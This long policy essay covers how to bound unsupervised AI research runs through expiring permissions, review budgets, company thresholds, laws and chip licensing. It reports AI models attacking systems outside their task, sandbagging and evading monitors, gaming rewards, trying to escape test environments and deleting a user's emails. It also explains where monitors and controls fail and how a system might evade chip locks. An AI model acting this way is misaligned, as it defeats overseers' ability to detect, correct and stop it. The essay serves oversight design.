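Independent tests can catch what a developer's own tests miss. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test in which models could attack surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Later that September, AISI reported that in its own simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two tests used different situations, so both results can be correct. A successor that behaved like Astra would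 look safe if it only had to pass OpenAI's test.

### Who would notice that a threshold had been crossed

A threshold only helps if somebody tests for it and acts on the result. When OpenAI suspected in August that Astra might be Critical, it gathered more evidence for several weeks, delayed parts of the model's development and release, and strengthened its safeguards. If Astra had been improving in an abandoned data centre, it could have reached the same abilities with nobody there to delay it or strengthen the safeguards.

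The makers could leave automatic tests running, but tests become outdated. OpenAI has retired both tests it used to identify High cyber ability because its models had reached the top of the scale. Astra scored 100% on a replacement, and OpenAI suspected that the model already knew some of the flaws in it, so it built another test from newer flaws. An abandoned system that kept taking the old test would keep scoring 100%, however much more dangerous it became.

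A model could also hide what it can do. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on purpose and conceal it, the company's monitors usually missed the deception. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch the model if it did this without being told to. Because OpenAI had to instruct Astra to behave this way, the experiment shows that the model can do so, not that it tends to. But AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found some kind of cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. People discover such problems largely by reading test records, including those of tests that a model appears to have passed.

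If a system is merely unattended, its makers can test it when they return, and the danger is what it does before then. Makers who have been shut out of a system could test the last copy they hold, but they would learn little about versions the system had built since. If a system has been abandoned, people might not know there was anything to test until it attacked someone.

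## Setting limits on a single unsupervised research run

Any limit that depends on a person pressing stop will fail when nobody is there to press it, and it can fail even when the person is a short distance away. In early 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, the harness from the shadow evaluations, began deleting the emails of Meta's director of AI safety. She couldn't stop it from her phone, and was able to stop it only because she was close enough to run to her computer. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote in a post quoted by the security news site Krebs on Security (2026).

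### Off-switches and expiring permissions

An expiring permission is access to compute, money or accounts that ends on a set date unless a person renews it. A run that depends on one stops if nobody acts, whereas a run with only an off-switch continues. Many trains similarly brake automatically unless the driver keeps operating a pedal or handle.

| Case | Off-switch | Expiring permission |
|---|---|---|
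| Unattended | Works once someone notices a problem and can reach the switch | Ends the run by a set date even if nobody notices anything |
| Abandoned | Nobody presses it | Ends the run, unless a card or contract renews the access automatically |
| Shut out | The makers press it, but the system no longer depends on what it controls | Works only on access that someone outside the system still controls, such as a rented server |
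| Extinct | Nobody can press it | Ends the run if the machines that check the date still work, though the power would probably fail first |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, limits unsupervised runs on a small scale. A user can ask it to repeat a task at intervals, such as checking every hour whether a program has finished compiling. These tasks expire seven days after the user creates them, which "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run". An expiring task runs one last time and deletes itself, and a user who still wants it has to create it again. When the feature came out, tasks lasted three days, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic turns Claude Code into a background worker with local scheduled tasks*.

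The seven-day limit does not apply to Anthropic's cloud tasks, which run on the company's servers and keep working when the user's laptop is closed. Anthropic recommends them to people who want a lasting schedule. Someone who deliberately sets up a long-lived task can still forget about it a year later.

An expiring permission works only if a person decides each renewal. Automatic monthly card payments renew access without such a decision. An agent that can schedule its own work might also renew its own permission, unless the developer reserves that step for people. In Claude Code's self-paced loops, for example, if the agent neither schedules its next turn nor ends the loop, the software wakes it once more about 20 minutes later and then ends the loop. This stops a stalled agent, but one that keeps scheduling turns can continue until the seven-day limit.

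### What each limit bounds and what it misses

Agents have sometimes exceeded the limits people set for them, so something outside the agent should enforce each limit where possible. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, suggests putting time limits on the infrastructure an agent uses.

Clock time is the easiest thing to limit. A deadline limits how long a mistake can continue, but it is a poor guide to how much an agent will do in that time. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent spent about 90% of its ten weeks waiting, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy network would finish more than eight hours before a one-day deadline.

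A cap on compute limits the number of experiments an agent can run and the size of any model it can train, so it is the best protection against an unplanned successor. But an agent that becomes more efficient can do more within the same cap. GenericAgent, an open-source agent system from 2026, saves procedures from finished tasks and reuses them. When its developers gave it nine similar research tasks in a row, its token use fell from about 222,000 on the first to 23,000 on the ninth, so a budget that covered only the first task would have covered nine tasks at the ninth task's rate.

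Outsiders would also struggle to check a compute limit. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no systematic reporting of how much compute laboratories give to AI-directed experiments.

A spending limit restricts what an agent can buy, including computing power from another supplier. If the agent can earn money, the limit has to apply to its total spending, because limiting only its starting balance would leave it free to spend what it earns. But harmful work can be cheap, as shown by the $168 median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's Zero Energy runs.

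A cap on the number of parallel agents limits how fast a run can go and how much work people will have to review. The count should include subagents and copies. The cap doesn't restrict communication between agents, so that needs a separate limit. If fifty agents share a message board, one agent's error can spread to the other 49.

Subject matter is harder to control. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises outside testers to state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in every prompt, and to write them as instructions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if a connection turns out to be open, unlike the statement "You do not have internet access", which would then be false.

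Written instructions may also become less effective as a run goes on. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at retaining instructions during long runs until it trained them to do better. Limiting the subject matter restricts only what an agent works on, so it could still develop dangerous abilities as a by-product.

Some actions can't be undone, such as publishing a document, paying a stranger or deleting the only copy of a file. Forbidding them limits the damage from a bad decision. In Claude Code's default instructions for unattended loops, the agent may delete files or send code to a shared repository only to continue work the user has already authorised. But many actions are reversible only if someone notices in time. A person can restore a deleted file from a backup next week, but perhaps not next year, so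 an abandoned agent can do permanent damage with actions that looked reversible when its owner approved them. Reading confidential material is also hard to reverse, and Sarma and colleagues note that research agents inside laboratories have insider-level access to the most sensitive code, data and models.

Restricting changes to the weights or harness limits how far a system can drift from the version people tested. Keeping old versions also lets people reverse a bad change, provided they notice it. In February 2026, Anthropic staff saw signs that Claude Mythos Preview was gaming its rewards during training, so they discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier saved version.

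A rule about the harness also has to cover notes and saved procedures. GenericAgent became almost ten times as efficient without any change to its model or basic tools, so a rule that protected only the program code would not have covered any of that improvement.

The last limit is a set of approval points, where a person has to agree before the next stage begins. These restrict how far an agent can go in a wrong direction, and they work like expiring permissions as long as no answer counts as a refusal. Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes an agent for managing cloud systems that either proposes each action and waits, or acts immediately and reports afterwards. The software enforces approval only for operations on Microsoft's own cloud infrastructure.

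Approval points catch only problems in what the approver checks. Microsoft advises customers to let the agent act alone when they always approve its proposals. That is sensible for routine repairs, but each stage of a research project is new, so approval of earlier stages is weak evidence about the next one. Teaching slides from UT Austin on building agents recommend that each approval cover one exact effect. If a teacher approves a list of grades and the agent then changes a score or a recipient, the teacher has to approve the list again.

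### A written policy for working overnight

GenericAgent's developers have published an example of a complete policy for unattended work. The agent starts after its user has been away from the computer for 30 minutes. It may inspect the computer, write reports, build tools and do reversible local maintenance. It may not publish anything outside the computer, make payments or make destructive changes to the system.

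The agent received no task for the night and chose its own from a set of built-in routines. Over more than 15 rounds of work, it checked which programs were using the network and found a stock-trading application occupying 939 ports at three in the morning. It wrote three monitoring tools, summarised technology news, found two security flaws in an installed software package, and corrected an inconsistency in its own file names. The developers say it stayed within the policy throughout. They picked this session from more than 500 to show the range of what the agent can do, so it isn't evidence of what a typical night looks like.

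The list of permitted actions is good, and it is short enough for a user to check. Building tools needs the most scrutiny because the agent can keep using the tools it builds, which makes tool-building a modest form of self-improvement.

More seriously, the policy sets no date for the work to end. The user's absence starts the agent, so if the user never came back, the agent would start every night. GenericAgent pauses and asks a person for help after a small correction and then a change of strategy have both failed. But an agent that finds port scans and news summaries to do every night may never fail at anything. Adding a sentence such as "Stop after three nights unless the user has signed in" would close this gap.

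### A specification for 100 agents over 30 days

Larger runs involve harder choices, mainly because people have to read what the agents produce. A hundred agents working around the clock for 30 days put in 72,000 agent-hours. If a person spends five minutes reviewing every eight agent-hours, the 9,000 reviews take 750 hours, or 25 hours a day. That would require four or five people working full-time for the month.

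The agents would also lose a lot of time if they had to wait for each review. If reviewers worked from nine to five on weekdays, an agent could finish at most two eight-hour stretches per working day, one during office hours and one in the evening. It would work for at most 80 of the 168 hours in a week.

Suppose instead that the project has one reviewer with 150 hours to spend. Something has to give.

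| Choice | What 150 hours would cover | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer agents | 20 agents for 30 days | Four-fifths of the work |
| A shorter run | 100 agents for six days | Any result that takes longer than six days |
| Rarer reviews | One review per 40 agent-hours | An agent can follow a mistake for most of two days |
| Quicker reviews | One minute for each eight agent-hours | Anything that takes more than a glance to notice |
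| A random sample | One stretch in five | A single bad stretch has an 80% chance of going unread |

Sampling works better for persistent faults than for isolated ones. If an agent misbehaves in ten separate stretches, the chance that the reviewer sees none of them falls to about 11%.

A combination works better than any single choice. The agents could work in ten projects of ten agents each, and a person could spend half an hour on each project every Monday, Wednesday and Friday before renewing its access. That would take about 65 hours over the month. If an automatic monitor flagged 2% of the eight-hour stretches, a person would need 45 hours to examine each flagged stretch for 15 minutes. Reading a random 5% of all the stretches for five minutes each would take another 37 or 38 hours, bringing the total to just under 150.

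| Limit | Setting | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | Each project's access lasts until the next review day, and all access ends on day 30 | The agents save their work and stop |
| Compute | A fixed set of chips, too few to train a model of the agents' own size | No more chips arrive |
| Money | Up to $16,000 per project at each renewal, counting everything the agents spend | The allowance runs out |
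| Parallel agents | Ten per project, including subagents and copies, with no messages between projects | No new agents start |
| Subject matter | One written question per project and a list of excluded subjects | The question stays the same |
| Irreversible actions | No publishing, deleting or outside payments; requests go into a queue | The requests wait |
| Weights and harness | Agents may test changes on a copy, but only a person can put a new version into use | The old version stays in use |
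| New stage | A person reads the results and approves the next plan | The stage doesn't begin |

The longest gap between reviews is the weekend. If the monitor and the sample both miss a problem that begins on a Friday afternoon, one project can run for 720 agent-hours before anyone reviews it. The $16,000 allowance covers those hours at about $22 each, the price of Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents. If everyone connected with the run disappeared just after a Friday renewal, all 100 agents would stop by Monday.

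In half an hour, a reviewer can see whether a project is still on its question and whether the record shows any of the warning signs common in long runs. Judging whether the research is sound takes longer and should happen at the approval points, where a specialist might need a day per project. The 150 hours don't include that time.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic paused and resumed

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused its own staff's access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited use inside the company, it behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. OpenAI turned those failures into new tests, trained the model further, and gave users a better view of what it was doing.

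It also built a monitor that follows a whole run, because steps that each look harmless can add up to something unacceptable. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. If nobody answers, the session stays paused. The monitor won't stop a run that never triggers it, so such a run would still need an end date.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier tasks. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. Several weeks after access resumed, OpenAI had seen no serious breach. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI was evaluating its own safeguards, and the replay covered only a few tasks.

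OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes further pauses that summer. The company halted one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. After the attack on Hugging Face, it had also stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then decided case by case which runs could restart.

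OpenAI's new alarm for such runs depends more on people than the July monitor does. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. An abandoned project would have no staff to do this. Even with staff, 100 agents could run for a combined 100 agent-hours during those two 30-minute periods.

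Anthropic stopped work twice, first in April, when it froze changes to its training environments, the practice tasks on which models earn rewards, for about a month. Anthropic explains that it had been producing environments faster than its systems could check them, and that people had to judge each one the checks flagged. Reviewers had also dismissed some real problems as false alarms. During the freeze, the company found faults in more than 10% of the environments in use. Each repaired environment had to pass a new review before Anthropic could use it in another training run, so an environment that nobody reviewed stayed out.

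Anthropic also paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks after three incidents it disclosed in July, and used the time to build a detector for attempts to leave a test environment. By 31 August most training in these environments had resumed, but some were still waiting for human review and others for a better detector. In a later report, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given it no warning of the problem. It has since added a test in which the assigned task has no permitted solution. Such tasks will also come up in long unsupervised runs, so the instructions for those runs should allow "this can't be done within the rules" as a final report.

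In all these cases, the companies had staff who could notice the trouble and stop the work, so the pauses are weak evidence about a system that nobody is watching. The restart rules are more relevant, even to an abandoned system, because they keep work stopped until a person approves it.

### Who owns an agent after its project ends

If a permission has to be renewed, a specific person needs to be responsible for renewing it. Tech Policy Press points out that people and organisations are still answerable for the goals and access they give an agent, and for choosing to deploy it. But when that responsibility is assigned to a whole department, often nobody takes it on in practice, as Arrakis Security found with the dormant agents in its customers' systems.

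Every running agent should therefore have a named owner and a named successor who has agreed to take over if the owner leaves, falls ill or dies. If neither is available, the agent's access should end at the next renewal date. A manager who wants the agent back can restart it under a new owner's name, which takes a few minutes and makes someone ask what the agent is for.

When a project closes, the owner has to end the agent, hand it to another owner or store it. Storing it means keeping its files but revoking its keys, cutting off its money and cancelling its schedule. In each case, the closing checklist has to include scheduled jobs and any tasks the agent has passed to other agents.

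In Claude Code, closing the window does not always stop a run, because a user can move a session into the background, where its recurring tasks continue. Cloud tasks can also start in response to events on GitHub, a site where developers share code. If a team dissolved but left such a task in place, a stranger's contribution to its old project might start the agent again years later.

When a company closes, no colleagues are left to take over its agents. Whoever winds up its affairs should shut down the agents before selling the accounts and machines they use, or require the buyer to sign as their new owner. As a backstop, the host could stop service when it can't reach the last named owner, which would work even if the company's records were a mess.

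### Whether the limits cost too much research

One objection to these limits is that they slow down useful work. OpenAI says its new security requirements caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and it estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. GenericAgent's developers argue that an agent's permissions limit how much it can learn, and that narrowing them leads to a system that is "safe, but useless". Safdar and Saadeldin's work offers some support for this argument, since their agent got past its first plateau only after the researchers gave it more freedom.

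But people gave it that freedom after looking at its results and seeing that it was stuck, and each time the interruption got the research moving again. An agent on a plateau loses very little when its permission expires, and it may get a better question to work on. Most of the improvement in the longest runs also came early, so a review after the first week would have interrupted little progress.

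Human review also costs little compared with a large run. At $22 per agent-hour, the 72,000 hours would cost almost $1.6 million. Even the full 750 hours of review, at $100 an hour, would cost $75,000, less than 5% of that. The argument weakens as agents get cheaper. If agents cost a dollar an hour, the review would cost slightly more than the run, and a company would be tempted to skip it.

How much a limit disrupts research also depends on how well people design it. OpenAI made its July safeguards deliberately cautious and has since tuned them to interrupt less often, which it says did not weaken them. When a permission expires, the run should pause and save its state, so that a reviewer's day off delays the project by a day instead of ending it. Limits on publishing and payment hardly slow research, since the agents can keep working while their requests wait.

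The remaining drawback is that a company that sets these limits can fall behind a rival that doesn't. Better design can reduce this drawback, but no company can remove it alone. Anthropic makes a similar distinction between one company slowing down for safety and a whole industry doing so, and says an industry-wide slowdown needs coordination between governments and companies.

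## Company thresholds, laws and agreements on self-directed AI development

Most rules on AI development are instructions to a company, and they work while the company is running and has access to its model. For an AI whose creators are gone, a rule is useful only if it still applies after the developer has stopped work, gone bankrupt or lost control of the model, and very few rules would still apply then.

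### What three companies have promised

A capability threshold is a predefined level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which defines its High and Critical ratings, covers self-improvement, which could create "new challenges for human control of AI systems". Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework.

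The table paraphrases the companies' thresholds for automated research. OpenAI's thresholds are from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's are from September 2025. Anthropic's definition below comes from the 2025 version of its policy. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 as version 3, which still has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

| Threshold | What has to happen | What it triggers |
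|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model can fully automate AI research. Signs would be an agent better than human research scientists, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
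| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | AI causes as much progress in one year as two average years brought between 2018 and 2024 | Published reports on the risks, with no automatic pause |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security, and a review of the safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | A model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | The same review, with stricter security |

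A company would meet Anthropic's 2025 definition if AI doubled its progress, while OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold speed-up or an agent that outperforms human scientists. OpenAI's High level measures how much a model helps people, so a model can reach it without being able to do anything useful after those people leave.

OpenAI's Critical level is the closest to the capability an abandoned system would need to continue its own development. But OpenAI's managers would have to order the halt that this level requires. If the company had dissolved, a system could pass the threshold without anyone there measuring it.

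OpenAI's handling of cybersecurity suggests how a halt over self-improvement might work. Its 2025 policy requires the same response to a Critical rating in either area. While OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development, it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. OpenAI reports that on 28 August 2026 it restarted the large training run it had held back. It released Astra on 3 September, two days after rating it Critical. The delay lasted weeks and ended when OpenAI judged its own safeguards good enough. A Critical rating for self-improvement might lead to a similarly short halt.

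### The first released model at High

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), it is the first model available outside the company to meet the High threshold for self-improvement. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol falls below that threshold, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) also reports. OpenAI's wording does not rule out that an unreleased model met the threshold earlier.

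OpenAI evaluated the model's behaviour and improved the isolation of its research environments before letting more of its staff use the model for coding. It also built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting the High rating. He calls the safeguards "not nothing" but doesn't expect them to be enough when it matters most. One reason for doubt is that, according to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, at least in some tests, and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz still thinks monitors that see both the model's reasoning and its actions could, for now, catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

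All these safeguards depend on OpenAI. They suit a model left unattended overnight, because Control Room keeps monitoring it. If OpenAI closed, Control Room would shut down, but so would most of the servers that run the model. Like OpenAI's other monitoring, Control Room can't monitor a copy on someone else's machines, so protecting the weights from theft matters more if the developer might lose control.

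### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic that the company had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The study's main estimate was a speed-up of about 1.9 times.

The case is strong if the threshold means any doubling of Anthropic's progress. It is weaker under the 2025 definition, for three reasons.

The first is the cause of the speedup. METR's rough figures imply that Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI. If its rate of progress doubled, AI accounts for a factor of about 1.7, which is close to a doubling but short of one.

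The baseline also differs. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which it says may have been unusually slow, while the 2025 definition uses the average from 2018 to 2024. That definition measures growth in the effective training compute of the world's most capable model, whereas METR relied mainly on benchmark scores for Anthropic's own models, so two years of progress by one measure may not equal two years by the other.

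METR estimates a speed-up of between 1.3 and 3 times. Anthropic would be well below its threshold at the low end and, on almost any reading, well past it at the high end. The trend in the estimates supports Cotra's view. Mowshowitz notes that about six weeks before the study, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its safety document for Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 in a later one for a smaller model, Haiku.

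Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from resolving this, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full report.

It is also unclear how much would change if everyone agreed that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Version 3 of its policy dropped an earlier pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic can still choose to slow down. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. A bankrupt company couldn't choose to slow down, and its successor would have no duty to do so.

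### What AISI and RAND want to know

On the day of Amodei's announcement, AISI published its primer on automated research and a letter from its leaders to the British prime minister. AISI's main concern in the primer is that capabilities could advance faster than people can measure them, assess the risks, and develop and test protections. AISI also argues that as AI systems do a larger share of the work, each generation shapes the next more.

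According to Inc. Russia's summary, the letter warns that companies use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them, so governments could learn what the models can do far too late. Developers also decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders often can't check whether they keep to those limits. AISI plans to draft standards for monitoring advanced models, managing risk, and making automated research more transparent. Its leaders admit that they don't know when or by how much AI development will speed up, and that much of their data comes from the developers.

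AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) presents its practices as voluntary, though it says they could later inform formal technical standards.

At RAND, an American research organisation, Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting of three things:

- the share of AI research that companies have automated
- the compute they give to experiments that AI directs
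- how much of the improvement in their models comes from ideas that AI generated

The last of the three would be the most informative about a system working alone. A company could automate nearly all of its coding and experiments while people still supplied every idea that worked. If half of a new model's improvement came from AI's own ideas, the company would have much better evidence that progress could continue without its staff. This is also the hardest to measure, because a person may have suggested the topic and an AI the method. Sarma and colleagues add that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

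Disclosure helps only while an AI system's makers are still there to answer questions. A government could use it to identify systems that might keep going if their makers disappeared, but disclosure can't stop such a system afterwards.

### Laws that reach a working company

The American AI Kill Switch Act is the proposed law closest to the problem. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026), after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

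According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the act would require covered companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from processing requests, reduce its computing power, disable particular abilities or shut it down. The secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps after certain incidents, such as an AI sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, pursuing a goal its developer never intended, or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Unintended behaviour that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage would also count.

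Officials could use audits, operating data, on-site inspections and forensic reviews to verify that a company had obeyed. These checks are stronger than anything in the voluntary schemes. A company that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). At that maximum, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would lose a year's revenue in 25 days.

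But the bill covers a company only if it operates the system, offers it to outside users through a hosted service, and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The computing power used to develop the system must also have cost more than $100 million. A developer that shut down its service would fall outside the definition even if one of its agents was still running. Homeland Security would have no direct access to a covered company's servers, so the company would have to carry out the order itself, and it could not do that for a model it could no longer reach.

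Self-improvement isn't among the triggers Anadolu lists. If an AI followed its makers' instructions and trained a better successor overnight, it would trigger none of them unless something else went wrong.

Two American states have laws that rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. It also requires them to report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements. In the European Union, the AI Act requires companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The accompanying code of practice names loss of control as one of those risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the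 company estimates the severity and probability of risks from loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Rule | If the developer stops work | If it goes bankrupt | If it loses control of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Stops applying once the company no longer offers the model | Fines have little effect, and coverage ends with the service | Officials can issue an order, but the company may be unable to carry it out |
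| California and New York laws | Duties continue while the company still counts as a large developer | Nobody may be left to file a report | The developer has to report serious cases, but the laws provide no means of stopping the model |
| EU AI Act | Duties stay with the company that supplied the model | Regulators may have no company to deal with | The supplier has to report a serious incident and try to correct it |

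None of these rules requires a person to approve each new version of a model or sets a date by which an unsupervised run must end.

Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident* reports that President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that allows the government to assess the national-security risks of the most advanced systems before their public release. This pre-release assessment would not cover a system that improved itself inside a laboratory and was never released.

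EconoTimes reported in November that Californian nonprofits had sued to stop seven companies, in five developer groups, from building or deploying more capable systems. They also asked the court to bar AI systems from conducting or directing research into such systems on their own. That would prohibit self-directed AI development, but so far it is only a request, and an order would bind the companies named in it, not a system they no longer controlled.

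### Official guidance on agents working alone

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for training and evaluating AI agents in long runs with little supervision. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices include giving agents as little access as possible, using disposable machines, and building ways to block or terminate an agent quickly. The agencies also advise developers to assume that agents will often find any gap in the controls.

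The agencies' advice includes mapping and restricting the ways an agent could persist after a run is supposed to end. They single out copied weights and models that run without monitoring, the two things a developer would most want to rule out before leaving a project.

The guidance's definition of a "control incident" could miss an abandoned agent, though. It covers incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. If an agent's makers told it to keep improving a program and then went out of business, it could continue for years, change its own harness and train small successors without going beyond its instructions or compromising those controls.

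The centre that tests AI for the American government, which would have to develop this work further, has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

### Agreements between companies and countries

In September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, external auditors and board oversight. An auditor could check that a company reviews its unsupervised runs and keeps a working off-switch. But the accord is voluntary, nobody can enforce it in court, and a bankrupt company would stop paying its auditor.

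Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" at a summit in November 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. He told a parliamentary committee that AI systems able to build themselves were bringing the world to "a dangerous tipping point". ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* lists his four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about the risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. Bad actors must not have access to AI.

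The first and third of these could cover self-improvement, but both are designed for cases where there is a developer to examine. Trump has dismissed international guardrails, so the compact may not include the United States, where most of the leading companies are based.

At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, jointly proposed several "red lines" for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The rule also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability.

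That red line is worded as a limit on the system, so in principle it would apply whether or not the developer still existed, but compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors could look for large training runs, which take tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, and ask who approved each one. They would have almost no chance of spotting an agent that rewrote its own harness, because that takes no unusual amount of computing. A rule against all unapproved improvement would therefore be impossible to check fully. Inspectors could enforce a narrower rule against training a successor above a certain size without approval, though it would miss some real improvements.

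### Chips that stop unless someone renews their licence

Verification would be easier if the chips enforced some of the limits themselves. Under one proposal, an AI chip would run at full speed only while it held a valid licence, a short message signed with a secret key. The chip would check the signature, and when the licence expired it would slow down or stop until it received a new one. Nobody would have to act to trigger this, so it would still work if the developer were gone.

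How well this would work depends partly on how chips measure the length of a licence. A chip can use a clock, which someone might tamper with, or count calculations, which is harder to falsify. But if chips count calculations, a system could make a one-month licence last ten months by running them at a tenth of their capacity. It would get no more research done in total, but it would have more time to look for another supply of computing.

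It also matters who requests the renewal. If a cloud company renews the licences for all its machines each month, an abandoned agent on one of them keeps running. To prevent this, renewal would have to depend on a named customer confirming that the work should continue. A system that had shut out its makers could try to steal the signing key, bribe someone with access to it, or use the many older chips that have no such lock. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sign renewals, so every locked chip would stop within the licence period, or sooner if the power failed.

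Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that technical controls on chips and computing could let governments intervene suddenly in the world's computing when a dangerous advance appeared, slow the production of advanced chips, or build the controls into treaties. He writes that society currently has no way to choose to stop the creation of a superintelligence. The controls would also give whoever operated them enormous power over everyone else's computers, and a country would have good reason to refuse chips that a rival could turn off.

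### Why nobody can recall published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone who downloads them has a complete, working copy. The developer can take down the original file and change the licence terms for later users, but neither step affects copies already downloaded. The developer also has no connection to those copies through which to send commands.

Once a company has published a model's weights, every existing copy would work just as well if the company went bankrupt. The Kill Switch Act would mostly not apply to these models, since it covers companies that operate a system and offer it as a service.

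Governments can still intervene at four points. Before a developer publishes a system, which is irreversible, a government can require tests. After that, it can require data centres that rent out chips to identify their customers and cut off any system that nobody takes responsibility for. It can also hold the people who run a copy responsible for what the copy does, and limit access to the chips needed to train a successor.

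The last of these matters most for continued development. Running a published model is easy to hide because it takes only fairly modest hardware, but training a much better model is far harder to hide. A government may therefore be able to stop an abandoned copy from becoming much more capable, even if it can't stop the copy from running.

### Whether to make the limits binding

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *Reason* against the Kill Switch Act. He says the system involved in the attack on Hugging Face did what it was directed to do and found security flaws along the way, which in his view doesn't justify a mandatory switch. He thinks it very unlikely that the government could use the bill to stop such an attack quickly. He also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to do better.

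The point about speed is persuasive. The bill requires officials to establish that an incident has occurred, consult other departments and issue an order, which a company then has to carry out, and agents can do a lot in that time. The warning about a false baseline is less persuasive, because companies already choose their own thresholds, and Anthropic weakened its promise to pause without any law to encourage it.

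Another problem with premature rules is that a law defining dangerous self-improvement by today's benchmarks would soon be as out of date as the tests OpenAI has retired, and laws take much longer to change than tests.

Companies most often object that if American laboratories slow down, Chinese ones will take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. Part of their speed comes from training on the outputs of American models and copying methods that others have already shown to work. If American companies held back their models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have six months less material to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

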